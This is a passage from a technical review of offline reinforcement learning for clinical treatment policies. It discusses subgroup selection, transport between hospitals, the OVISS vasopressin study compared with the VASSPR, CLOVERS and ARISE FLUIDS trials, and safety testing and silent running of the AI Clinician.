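The more groups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a difference that isn't there. If a policy has no effect on anyone and researchers test 20 separate groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. They can reduce that chance to about 5% by testing each group at the 0.25% level, but they then need almost twice as many patients in each group to keep 80% power. A tree that searches dozens of measurements for the best split makes far more than 20 comparisons, and most of them don't appear in the published result.

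Keramati and colleagues use one set of patients to choose the groups and another to estimate the gains, which removes the bias from selecting groups on lucky results. If the sets are equal, each step has only half the data, and researchers who test several of the final groups still need to correct for multiple testing. *Finding Subgroups with Significant Treatment Effects* (2021) proposes building the tree to find groups with strong statistical evidence of an effect instead of large estimated effects. In its experiments, the evidence for these groups held up on new data at least as well as the evidence for groups found by other methods.

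Choosing the group with the largest estimated gain can also lead to unstable decisions and direct treatment to people whose benefit is uncertain, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns. For example, a group with an estimated gain of 10 points and a standard error of 8 ranks above one with a gain of 4 and a standard error of 1. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate gives a loss of 6 points for the first group and a gain of 2 for the second.

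### Models of hidden patient types

A patient's reactions to treatment can help reveal an important condition that is missing from the record. Suppose half of all patients are responders to a drug. After a dose, blood pressure rises in 80% of responders and 20% of the others. A patient whose pressure rises after one dose is 80% likely to be a responder, and a patient whose pressure rises after each of two doses is 94% likely to be one. A *partially observed* model adds this probability to the state to make up for the missing information. This works only if the model uses accurate reaction rates for each type of patient.

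A *hidden-parameter* model describes each patient with a few unrecorded numbers, $z$, so the chance of moving to the next state becomes $P(s'\mid s,a,z)$. The algorithm learns from earlier patients how $z$ changes the response to treatment, then estimates $z$ for each new patient. *Transfer Learning Across Patient Variations with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2016) states the main assumption, that a limited number of such parameters fully describes how one case differs from another. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) tested a later version on simulated HIV patients, whose illness depended on 22 hidden parameters. This version found a good policy for a new patient after one simulated course of treatment, but a real patient cannot go through a practice course and then start again.

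There is also a limit to what other patients' records can reveal about one person. Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, analysed a model in which the reward for patient $i$ at time $t$ is

$$R_{i,t}=\theta_i+\lambda_t+r(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a lasting difference between patients, $\lambda_t$ is a change over time that affects everyone, $r$ is the effect of the state and treatment, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. With $N$ patients and $T$ decisions each, the error in a policy's average value shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{NT}$, but the error in its value for one patient shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the first error but does not change the second. In intensive care, where a patient may have only 14 recorded decisions, estimates for individuals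 will therefore stay imprecise however large the database becomes. This basic model also assumes that $\theta_i$ does not change the effect of treatment, so patients can differ in baseline risk but not in how they respond.

Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, try to learn a policy for each patient using other patients' data as well as the patient's own. They give every patient a set of latent variables and add a penalty that pulls the variables of similar patients towards a shared centre. Treatments that doctors gave to one member of a group can then help to evaluate a policy for another. The method chooses policies that do well under the most pessimistic value estimate consistent with the data. The records for each group must still cover the treatments that the best policy would choose, a requirement that Miao and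 colleagues note is harder to meet in a subgroup than in the whole population.

Miao and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones in simulations and on real data. They also prove that, as data accumulate, its average shortfall from the best individual policies can shrink as fast as if the researchers had known from the start which patients belonged to which group. The proof assumes that patients in the same group have identical chances of each response to treatment, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real patients.

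### Moving a policy to another hospital

A policy's value at one hospital can be a poor guide to its value at another. Suppose that under some policy 90% of less ill patients and 60% of severely ill patients survive. At a hospital where 20% of patients are severely ill, overall survival is 84%, but where half are severely ill, it is 75%. Analysts can adjust for this by weighting each past patient by

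$$w_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $x$ is what the record shows at the start and each $p$ is the share of such patients at that hospital. Here each severely ill patient at the old hospital would count 2.5 times and each less ill patient 0.625 times. These weights alone reduce the effective sample size by 36%. Analysts must then multiply them by the importance weights for treatment, which usually reduces it further.

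This *transport* of results assumes that every kind of patient at the new hospital also appears in the old data, and that patients with the same record would fare equally well at both hospitals under the same policy. The second assumption can fail if one hospital has more nurses per patient, or measures lactate routinely while the other measures it only when a doctor is worried. The gain also depends on what doctors at the new hospital already do. In the Korean stroke registry, more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants. Rhee gives this as a reason an algorithm had little room to improve care there. There could be more room at hospitals that follow guidelines less closely.

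Apparent differences between hospitals can result from confounding. Across the registry's 20 hospitals, Rhee at first found larger estimated gains where doctors agreed less with the learned policy (correlation −0.495). After Rhee adjusted the reward for patients' prognosis, the correlation was −0.026. Pickard and colleagues warn that much research on sepsis policies relies on a few shared databases. Their own data cover a wider range of patients, from two academic and six community hospitals, but all eight belong to the same health system.

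### Did HeartSteps adapt to its users?

An algorithm that learns separately for each person will produce different policies even if everyone responds in the same way, because each person's data contain different random variation. *Did we personalize?* examined whether such variation could explain the apparent personalisation in the HeartSteps trial, which had 91 users. The researchers scored each user by the share of the time that the algorithm predicted a benefit from sending a walking suggestion, and treated a score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 as a sign of possible personalisation. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 had such a score.

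As in the Oralytics analysis, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times, here with a model of each user's walking in which suggestions had no effect. In about 20% of the simulations, more than 18 users had extreme scores, so chance could explain the observed total.

Adding the counts of high and low scores together, however, had hidden an excess of high scores. In the real trial, 17 users had scores of at least 0.9, more than in any simulated trial, and only one had a score of 0.1 or less, fewer than in any simulated trial. For 13 of these 18 users, the score was also unusual compared with simulations of that same person.

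The researchers also checked whether the algorithm had learned to respond to circumstances. For 39 of 60 users, it consistently predicted a different benefit depending on whether their recent activity at that time of day had been more or less variable than usual. For 7 of 12 users, the predicted benefit consistently differed between home and work. Both counts were higher than in any simulated trial. The designers had also expected recent use of the app to matter, but the predictions consistently varied with it for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than in the simulations.

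These results are good evidence that the algorithm learned something beyond noise, provided that the model of walking is roughly right. The analysis was exploratory, and the simulations kept most of the users' circumstances fixed even though suggestions could have changed some of them. The results are weaker evidence that users needed different policies. For seventeen people, suggestions nearly always looked helpful, so the same rule of sending suggestions could have worked for all of them. For most of the users affected by variable activity, suggestions seemed more helpful when activity was less variable, and a shared rule could include that too.

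### Severity of illness

Data from the stroke registry hinted that severely ill patients might benefit more from treatment. Rhee fitted separate outcome models to treated and untreated patients to estimate the treatment effect at different levels of stroke severity, and found it 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones. The ratio was 3.4 when calculated from values taken directly from training. Rhee treats the pattern only as a hypothesis for a future trial.

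That caution is justified, because a ratio can be large when both effects are tiny. The average effect in this analysis was less than 6% of the smallest difference that patients would notice. Severe strokes also leave more room for improvement, so the absolute benefit should increase somewhat with severity even if the relative benefit is the same for everyone. Both ratios also come from the same registry, so unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients could have affected both.

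*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) suggested that doctors might not want to rely on its learned policy for patients with high organ-failure scores, possibly because the data included too few of them. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) got its highest estimates by following the learned policy at medium severity and the doctors at low and high severity. Choosing between two policies at three severity levels allows eight combinations, so the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Still, leaving the most severely ill patients to doctors is sensible when the records contain little evidence about alternatives.

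### Fairness and under-represented groups

A policy can have a high average value and still favour some groups of patients. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) examined this with data from PowerED, a digital health study of 207 patients that aimed to reduce opioid misuse. A policy is *counterfactually fair* if a patient would have had the same chance of treatment had they belonged to a different group, for example the other sex. The policy that used all the available information generally had the highest estimated value but was the least fair. It gave more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. A policy that chose at random was perfectly fair by this definition but had a lower value.

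The researchers' method reduced the unfairness but didn't remove it. They held back a fifth of the data, about 41 patients, for evaluation, so comparisons of value between ethnic groups would be very imprecise. Equal access to treatment also doesn't guarantee equal benefit, since a treatment may work better for one group than another.

In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) set a separate safety threshold for each protected group of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Their method aims to equalise either harm or the share of patients covered across groups. They report about the same estimated value as simpler methods, with better fairness scores. These are off-policy estimates, so the method could still fail to protect a group whose records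 are few or misleading.

Small groups are the hardest to check. If a group makes up 5% of the weighted information and the effective sample size is 50, the group has about 2.5 effective patients. In the Korean registry, estimated treatment effects varied irregularly with sex and age. Rhee attributes this to extrapolation and warns against reading it as a real disparity. Analysts can also miss a disparity because of the data they choose. The 44 characteristics in Keramati and colleagues' sepsis analysis included sex and age but not race, so their tree could not separate patients by race. They also required at least 1,000 patients in each group, which makes the estimates steadier but prevents the tree from isolating smaller groups.

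### One policy or many?

The case for individual policies is that a policy chosen for its average result mostly serves the largest group. Miao and colleagues warn that such a policy may be a poor choice for under-represented or vulnerable people, such as those in rural areas. However, a simpler policy requires estimating fewer effects and can draw on everyone's data. Rhee recommends simpler methods when the patient's recorded state hardly changes between decisions, as in the stroke registry.

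A calculation shows how the balance depends on the number of groups. Suppose the effective sample size is 50, 20% of patients die, and researchers adopt the new policy wherever its estimated gain is positive. They can make one decision for everyone, a separate decision for two groups of 80% and 20%, or a separate decision for 20 equal groups. Assume that errors are normally distributed and that no group mixes patients who benefit with patients who are harmed, except when there is one decision for everyone. The expected gains in survival, in percentage points, are:

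| Decisions | 80% gain 2 points, 20% lose 6 | Everyone gains 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| One for each of two groups | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| One for each of 20 groups | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Dividing patients into two groups works much better than keeping them in one if they really differ, and only slightly worse if they don't. Using twenty groups works worse than using two in both cases. This favours dividing patients by one or two characteristics that doctors already have good reason to think important. Dividing them by an irrelevant characteristic would leave the gain at about 0.2, even if patients really differ.

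The calculation also weakens the claim that a pooled policy is safer. Patients whom the policy harms have a 53% chance of receiving it when researchers make one decision for everyone, compared with 32% when they decide for those patients separately. A pooled estimate is more precise, but for a small group it mostly reflects data from other patients. When the records contain too little about a group's patients, continuing their usual care is generally safer than switching them to a policy that seemed to work for everyone else.

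## Retrospective estimates set against randomised trials

Hidden confounding, poor overlap and differences between patients can all distort an estimate from past records. Comparing such an estimate with a randomised trial of a similar decision is one way to find out how much they matter. For septic shock there are now two rough comparisons, one on when to start the drug vasopressin and one on the balance between fluid and vasopressors. In both, the trials tested fixed strategies for whole groups of patients, whereas the algorithms' recommendations varied from patient to patient.

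### The OVISS study

Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Doctors usually add it when norepinephrine alone does not raise a patient's blood pressure enough. Guidelines suggest adding it at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25–0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, but nobody has established the best time to start it.

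In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used offline reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

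The algorithm had one decision to make each hour, for up to 120 hours: start vasopressin or not. The state combined fixed facts such as age and existing illnesses with 14 measurements that changed from hour to hour. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood lactate, blood pressure, the SOFA score for organ failure and the norepinephrine dose. In the 10,217 outside patients, the rule would have used vasopressin far more often than doctors did:

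| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The choice of reward may explain part of this. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and part of the SOFA score depends on the norepinephrine dose. Three of the reward's five components would therefore tend to improve after vasopressin even if the drug did not reduce mortality.

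Weighted importance sampling put the rule's average reward 31 points above the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). These points are on the study's own reward scale, so they don't measure lives saved. The estimate for deaths alone also favoured the rule. Among the 628 Californian test patients, the difference was 15 points, but the interval (−48 to 129) was too wide to show whether the rule or the doctors did better.

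The better-known result comes from a concordance analysis, which compared hours when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule and hours when they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences, agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If agreement caused the difference, it would lower a death rate of 40%, about the average in these patients, to roughly 35%. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* described the result as a 19% reduction in the odds of death compared with usual care. But the gain over usual care would be smaller, because usual care includes many hours of agreement.

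In the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, the rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients. Doctors gave it to 2,362 of them at some point, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338, about 4% of the 8,884. The main article does not report an effective sample size.

### Differences between sites

The rule would have treated 87–89% of patients in each of the three outside databases, but the doctors' habits varied widely:

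| Database | Doctors gave vasopressin | Median norepinephrine dose, doctors | Median norepinephrine dose, rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (one Boston hospital) | 49% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| UPMC (18 Pennsylvania hospitals) | 24% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

At the Californian hospitals where the algorithm learned the rule, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14. The rule therefore looks early compared with practice in Pennsylvania, but not compared with the practice it learned from. In Boston, it would have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did, but an hour later, measured from the onset of shock.

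The databases may also differ in what they record. In the Pennsylvania database, 75% of patients were recorded as being on a ventilator at some point, compared with 9% in the Boston database. Both groups were in septic shock, so differences in illness and practice are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the Boston records missed many ventilated patients, adjusting for ventilation there would remove little confounding.

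### How well the result held up

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for hidden confounding in three ways. They first calculated an E-value of 1.46, using the standard conversion for a common outcome. This means that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the association statistically insignificant. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly affect survival that strongly, but it would also have to be linked to agreement with the rule.

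The second check added characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit. In the Pennsylvania data this gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01), in the same direction as the main result but no longer statistically significant.

The third check was for associations that should not exist. Agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in odd or even time blocks (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This was a weak test of confounding by severity, since sicker patients are more likely to die in either kind of block. In a more useful test, the learned rule was replaced with one that started vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in everyone. Agreement with that rule was not associated with lower mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), so not every early-start rule would produce the learned rule's result in these data.

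Other changes to the analysis weakened the result. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when every component of the reward had equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). None of these choices is obviously correct, so a doctor using the rule would have to trust the combination the researchers chose.

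Agreement with a protocol was also associated with survival in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026). The study examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and to withhold it below that dose. Of the patients whose care followed the protocol, 30.6% died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was still associated with death (odds ratio 2.27, 1.08 to 4.85), a stronger association than in OVISS.

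The study's figures imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated according to the protocol never needed enough norepinephrine to reach the threshold. Their treatment matched the protocol because their shock was milder, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for that difference. The protocol and the OVISS rule conflict for patients on low doses of norepinephrine, yet agreement with each looks beneficial. But two-thirds of the departures from the protocol were failures to give vasopressin to patients on higher doses, for whom the OVISS rule would often have recommended it too.

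### The VASSPR trial

In October 2026, researchers at Intermountain Health, a US hospital group, reported VASSPR, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. It compared starting vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine (or its equivalent in other vasopressors) reached 0.1 µg/kg/min with waiting until it reached 0.4. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*.

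VASSPR randomised hospitals instead of individual patients. A random draw decided which threshold each of 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho would recommend first, and each hospital then switched thresholds every month. All adults with septic shock entered the trial when they started on a vasopressor and stayed in the group for the threshold then in force. The trial used a special electronic order for nurses to start vasopressin at the assigned threshold, and pop-up alerts reminded doctors to use it. Doctors could still override the recommendation for any patient. An ethics board waived consent because both thresholds were within ordinary practice and treatment often had to start within minutes.

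The trial enrolled 3,959 adults. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports no significant differences between the groups over 28 days in survival, time since leaving hospital or other measures of recovery. Slightly more patients in the earlier group had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood.

A trial can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when one exists. The planners calculated that the expected 2,050 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. The trial had almost twice as many patients, so it could detect smaller effects. If a third of patients died in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3 percentage points either side of zero, or a little further after allowing for similarities between patients at the same hospital.

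That is close to the effect one would predict from OVISS. The planners expected about 30% of patients never to reach the lower threshold, so the choice between thresholds could not affect them. If starting earlier reduced deaths from 40% to 35% among the rest, deaths in the whole trial would fall by 3.5 percentage points. They would fall by less if doctors often ignored the recommendation, or if patients in the later group soon reached the higher threshold anyway. VASSPR is therefore evidence against a large benefit from starting vasopressin early in everyone, but it could not easily rule out a saving of one or two lives per 100 patients.

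VASSPR tested the effect of a hospital recommending a fixed threshold of 0.1 µg/kg/min instead of 0.4, with the final decision left to doctors. It did not test the OVISS rule, which has no single threshold because it also considers lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. A quarter of the rule's recommended starts came at 0.08 µg/kg/min or less, below VASSPR's lower threshold, and another quarter came at 0.45 or more, above the higher one.

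VASSPR bears more directly on a conclusion that some readers drew from OVISS. A clinician quoted by CHEST Physician said OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning made better decisions than doctors, but did show that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". VASSPR found no improvement in outcomes with earlier vasopressin, and in the OVISS data, treatment that agreed with the two-hour rule was not associated with better outcomes either.

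Earlier trials had given some reason to expect a benefit. VASST, which compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin in 778 patients, found no overall improvement in survival. But among patients with less severe shock, who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, 35.8% of those given vasopressin had died by 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. That limit is 0.19 µg/kg/min for an 80 kg patient, close to the OVISS median. The evidence that vasopressin's effect differed with severity was weak (p = 0.10). Peltan and colleagues designed VASSPR partly because of the subgroup result, but it did not find the same survival benefit.

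*ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, also describes the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected. It cites pooled trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs had a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). At a death rate of 40%, the OVISS odds ratio corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside that interval. The pooled trials make an effect this large unlikely but don't rule it out, though they mainly tested whether to use these drugs, not when to start them.

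### Less fluid and more vasopressor

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Two large trials have since tested a shift in the same direction.

The CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, enrolled 1,563 patients whose blood pressure had stayed low after 1 to 3 litres of fluid, at 60 US centres. For 24 hours, one group received restricted fluid and earlier vasopressors, while the other received more fluid first. The restricted group got about 2.1 litres less fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of that group and 14.9% of the other had died before going home. The 95% confidence interval for this 0.9-point difference ran from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths with restriction to 2.6 points more.

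Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) reported ARISE FLUIDS, a similar trial at 51 sites in three countries. They randomised 1,000 emergency department patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid, and analysed 963. In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped using fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor at once, though they could add small amounts of fluid if necessary. In the fluids group, doctors gave as much as another litre within an hour and added a vasopressor once they judged that the patient had received enough fluid.

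Over 24 hours, the vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid than the fluids group, and 86.5% of its patients received a vasopressor, compared with 67.6% in the fluids group. The main outcome, days alive and out of hospital by day 90, had a median of 76 in both groups, with an interval for the difference of −2.7 to 2.7 days. Fluid on the lungs was less common in the vasopressor group, at 0.6% compared with 5.0%.

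Patients who died within 90 days counted as having zero days. The lower quartile was 55 days in both groups, so fewer than a quarter of each group died, and a few more deaths would hardly change the median. CLOVERS measured deaths more directly, but its confidence interval includes a benefit that doctors would consider important.

Neither trial tested the AI Clinician. Both compared two strategies for the first 24 hours after enrolment, which for most patients came soon after they reached hospital. The AI Clinician adjusted doses throughout intensive care, and did not recommend less fluid for every patient. The trials show that giving whole groups of patients less fluid and more vasopressor improves survival modestly at most. If the AI Clinician's policy is much better than doctors' practice, the improvement must come largely from choosing the right patients and times for that change.

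### Bias or individual treatment?

Critical Care Reviews' *Faith evidence and the stars* argues that a run of neutral trials in critical care counts against giving everyone the same treatment, and that doctors should match treatment to the patient's physiology. On this view, the retrospective studies and the trials can both be right. Early vasopressin might help some patients and harm others. Starting it at a fixed threshold would then have no effect on average, while a rule that told these patients apart would save lives.

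The OVISS data offer some support. Agreement with the learned rule was associated with lower mortality, while agreement with the two-hour rule was not. Agreement with three other simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, was associated with higher mortality. However, unlike the simple rules, the learned rule came from a search for the best outcomes, and such a search through confounded records tends to pick treatments that only look good. If the confounding is similar at other hospitals, the learned rule could do well in their databases too without helping patients.

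Neutral trials also fit the simpler explanation that the timing of vasopressin makes little difference to anyone's survival. For benefits and harms to cancel out, the harms would have to be large, because the OVISS rule would leave so few patients untreated. Suppose that early vasopressin lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in the 87% of patients for whom the rule recommends the drug. If treating everyone early has no average effect, it must raise the risk in the other 13% by about 33 points. Even if treating everyone early saved three lives per 100 patients, the risk in this smaller group would still rise by about 10 points.

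In OVISS, Kalimouttou and colleagues found no sign of such harm. Among patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin, following the rule was not clearly associated with mortality. Confounding could have hidden some harm, but probably not one as large as 33 points.

An individual rule has more potential to help with timing. If the best norepinephrine dose at which to start vasopressin is 0.05 µg/kg/min in one patient and 0.5 in another, both VASSPR thresholds could be wrong for many patients. An individual rule could then improve on either threshold, even though almost everyone eventually needs the drug. But starting vasopressin at the wrong norepinephrine dose would have to do substantial harm, and about equal harm at both thresholds. On present evidence, bias is the more likely explanation for most of the apparent gain in OVISS, though individual timing may still offer a smaller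 benefit.

CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS provide less direct evidence of bias in the original evaluation of the AI Clinician, because they compared much cruder strategies than those the AI Clinician recommends. That evaluation was already too unreliable to establish a benefit, so the trials do not contradict any firm retrospective estimate.

### Studies that could decide between them

Without a new trial, researchers could begin by applying the OVISS evaluation methods to the two VASSPR thresholds, using the OVISS records, and comparing the estimate with VASSPR's result. If the methods estimated that a threshold of 0.1 saved five lives per 100 compared with 0.4, when the trial found no difference, that would be strong evidence of bias. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the patients and in how closely doctors followed the thresholds. *Effect of Early Adjunctive Vasopressin Initiation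 for Septic Shock Patients* compared starting vasopressin within six hours with usual care. It used a related approach called *target trial emulation*, which analyses records as if they came from a specified trial.

Researchers could also use the VASSPR data to test whether the OVISS rule identifies the right patients. Peltan and colleagues planned to let other researchers request anonymised data after publication. An analyst could group participants by what the rule would have recommended when they entered the trial, then compare the two thresholds within each group. Because the threshold in force was set at random, doctors' unrecorded reasons for their treatment choices could not bias the comparison. A group with 13% of the participants would have about 515 patients, enough to detect a 33-point harm easily but not a difference of a few points. The same approach would work for the AI Clinician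 with data from CLOVERS or ARISE FLUIDS.

Only a new trial can measure the effect of using the rule itself. The best comparison would be a fixed threshold chosen so that about the same share of patients received vasopressin, at about the same median norepinephrine dose. Better survival under the learned rule would then have to come from which patients it treated and when, whereas a benefit over usual care might come simply from giving more vasopressin. A third group with usual care would show whether either strategy improved on current practice.

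In such a trial, patients for whom the rule and the threshold gave the same advice would provide no information about which works better. Suppose the advice differs for 40% of patients, and the rule lowers the death rate in those patients from 40% to 35%. If the trial randomised everyone, the overall difference would be only 2 percentage points, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 18,600 patients. Randomising patients only when the recommendations first differed would take about 2,900, out of about 7,300 monitored by the software.

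Hospitals are beginning to build the necessary software. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic with a planned enrolment of about 300 patients. The electronic health record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin, with the timing defined by their norepinephrine dose. The main aim is to show that the two groups start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. A trial of a learned rule would need the same check, because if doctors overrode most of its recommendations, there would be little difference between the groups to measure.

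## Steps between a retrospective estimate and routine use

A randomised trial of a learned policy exposes patients to its mistakes, so developers first look for those mistakes in safer ways. Doctors can review individual cases, engineers can search its recommendations for dangerous doses, and a hospital can run the software on live data without showing anyone its advice. A policy can fail at any of these stages, but passing them all doesn't show that it makes patients healthier.

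### Reading individual cases

The simplest check is to show doctors a patient's whole trajectory, with the policy's recommendation beside each dose the patient received. A specialist would quickly question some bad recommendations that don't show up in an average value, such as the minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues' policies recommended for the sickest sepsis patients. Doctors can also find faulty data this way. A mean arterial pressure of 20 mmHg followed minutes later by one of 90 probably means a disconnected sensor, not a response to a drug. The most useful cases to read are those with the largest importance weights and those where the policy differs most from the treatment given.

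This kind of review can easily miss rare errors. If 1% of recommendations are dangerous, a random sample of 40 has a 67% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of about 300 is needed to reduce that chance to 5%. Reviewers who know that a patient died may also judge the advice by the outcome, so they should see the record only up to the decision. Even then, they can't tell from a case whether an unfamiliar dose is a mistake or an improvement on current practice.

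### Hazard tests of the AI Clinician

A hazard test lists doses that would be dangerous in particular circumstances and counts how often the policy recommends them. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards for the AI Clinician from expert opinion and earlier research, then checked 984,269 decision points from the Boston database. Two of the hazards involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to whether a patient has enough fluid.

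| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Decision points | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
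| Mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg or more, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Overall, clinicians made an unsafe choice at 21,489 decision points (2.2%) and the AI Clinician at 20,079 (2.0%). The clinicians' four counts add up to exactly 1,000 more than their total, perhaps because some decisions met two definitions or because one of the figures is wrong. The AI Clinician did better on three of the four hazards, and the difference on the other, third in the table, could be due to chance. The significance tests treated every decision as independent although each patient contributed many, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

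Festor and colleagues then took 30 points off the reward for every unsafe decision in the training records and retrained the system. The new version made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician. One likely reason for the small effect is that a single AI Clinician state can include some people with dangerously low blood pressure and others without it. A penalty only discourages unsafe doses, but software could block them outright and bring the count to zero, because the definitions use only recorded measurements.

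Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance. They estimated the policy's value at 99.5 before retraining and 90 afterwards, compared with 0 for the clinicians. These figures are hard to believe. On the AI Clinician's original scale, 0 would mean that about half of the clinicians' patients died. With the original discounting, even a policy that saved every patient would score only about 88 over an average stay. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether retraining preserved any benefit.

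The label "unsafe" is also imperfect, so 2.2% is not the clinicians' error rate. Doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage, and the records probably included some dying patients whose low pressure they had decided not to treat. Doctors were also more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

The test also detects only the hazards on its list. Festor and colleagues name several that they left out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. The test would also miss a series of doses that are each acceptable but harmful together.

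### Silent running and the AI Clinician's live studies

In *silent running*, or shadow mode, the software makes recommendations from live hospital data but doesn't show them to the doctors treating the patient. This reveals problems that can't be seen in a cleaned research database, such as missing measurements, late laboratory results and software crashes. It also prevents the policy from using readings taken after the decision, because those readings don't exist yet.

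Imperial College London, where several of the AI Clinician's developers work, registered two live studies. One, *AI Clinician XP1*, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. Researchers planned to run the system silently at two London hospital trusts, then show its advice to clinicians in a second stage. The registry entry for the other, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a recruitment target of 15. Intensive care doctors who were not treating the patients would state the doses they would give, see the system's doses, and state their own again. They would also rate each suggestion from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team planned to measure how often the necessary data were available and how long the system took to respond.

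The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units. The planned enrolment was 64, in two groups, patients and doctors. The study was meant to test whether the system could work in real time, in preparation for a large randomised trial. Its entry describes XP1's silent testing in the past tense but gives no results.

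Imperial College London last updated the XP2 entry on 28 February 2023, when the study was due to finish that June. One copy of the registry data lists the study as not yet enrolling, and another lists its status as unknown. Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study, and the randomised trial does not appear to have begun. Eight years after the original paper, the published evidence on the AI Clinician still comes from past records and simulated cases.

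Even a successful silent run can't show whether following the system's advice helps patients, because nobody acts on it. A silent run also tests recommendations one at a time. If the system would start a vasopressor at 09:00 but the doctor waits, its next recommendation, at 13:00, is for a patient who has gone four hours without the drug, which the system's own policy would have avoided.

### RL-DITR, from past records to 16 patients

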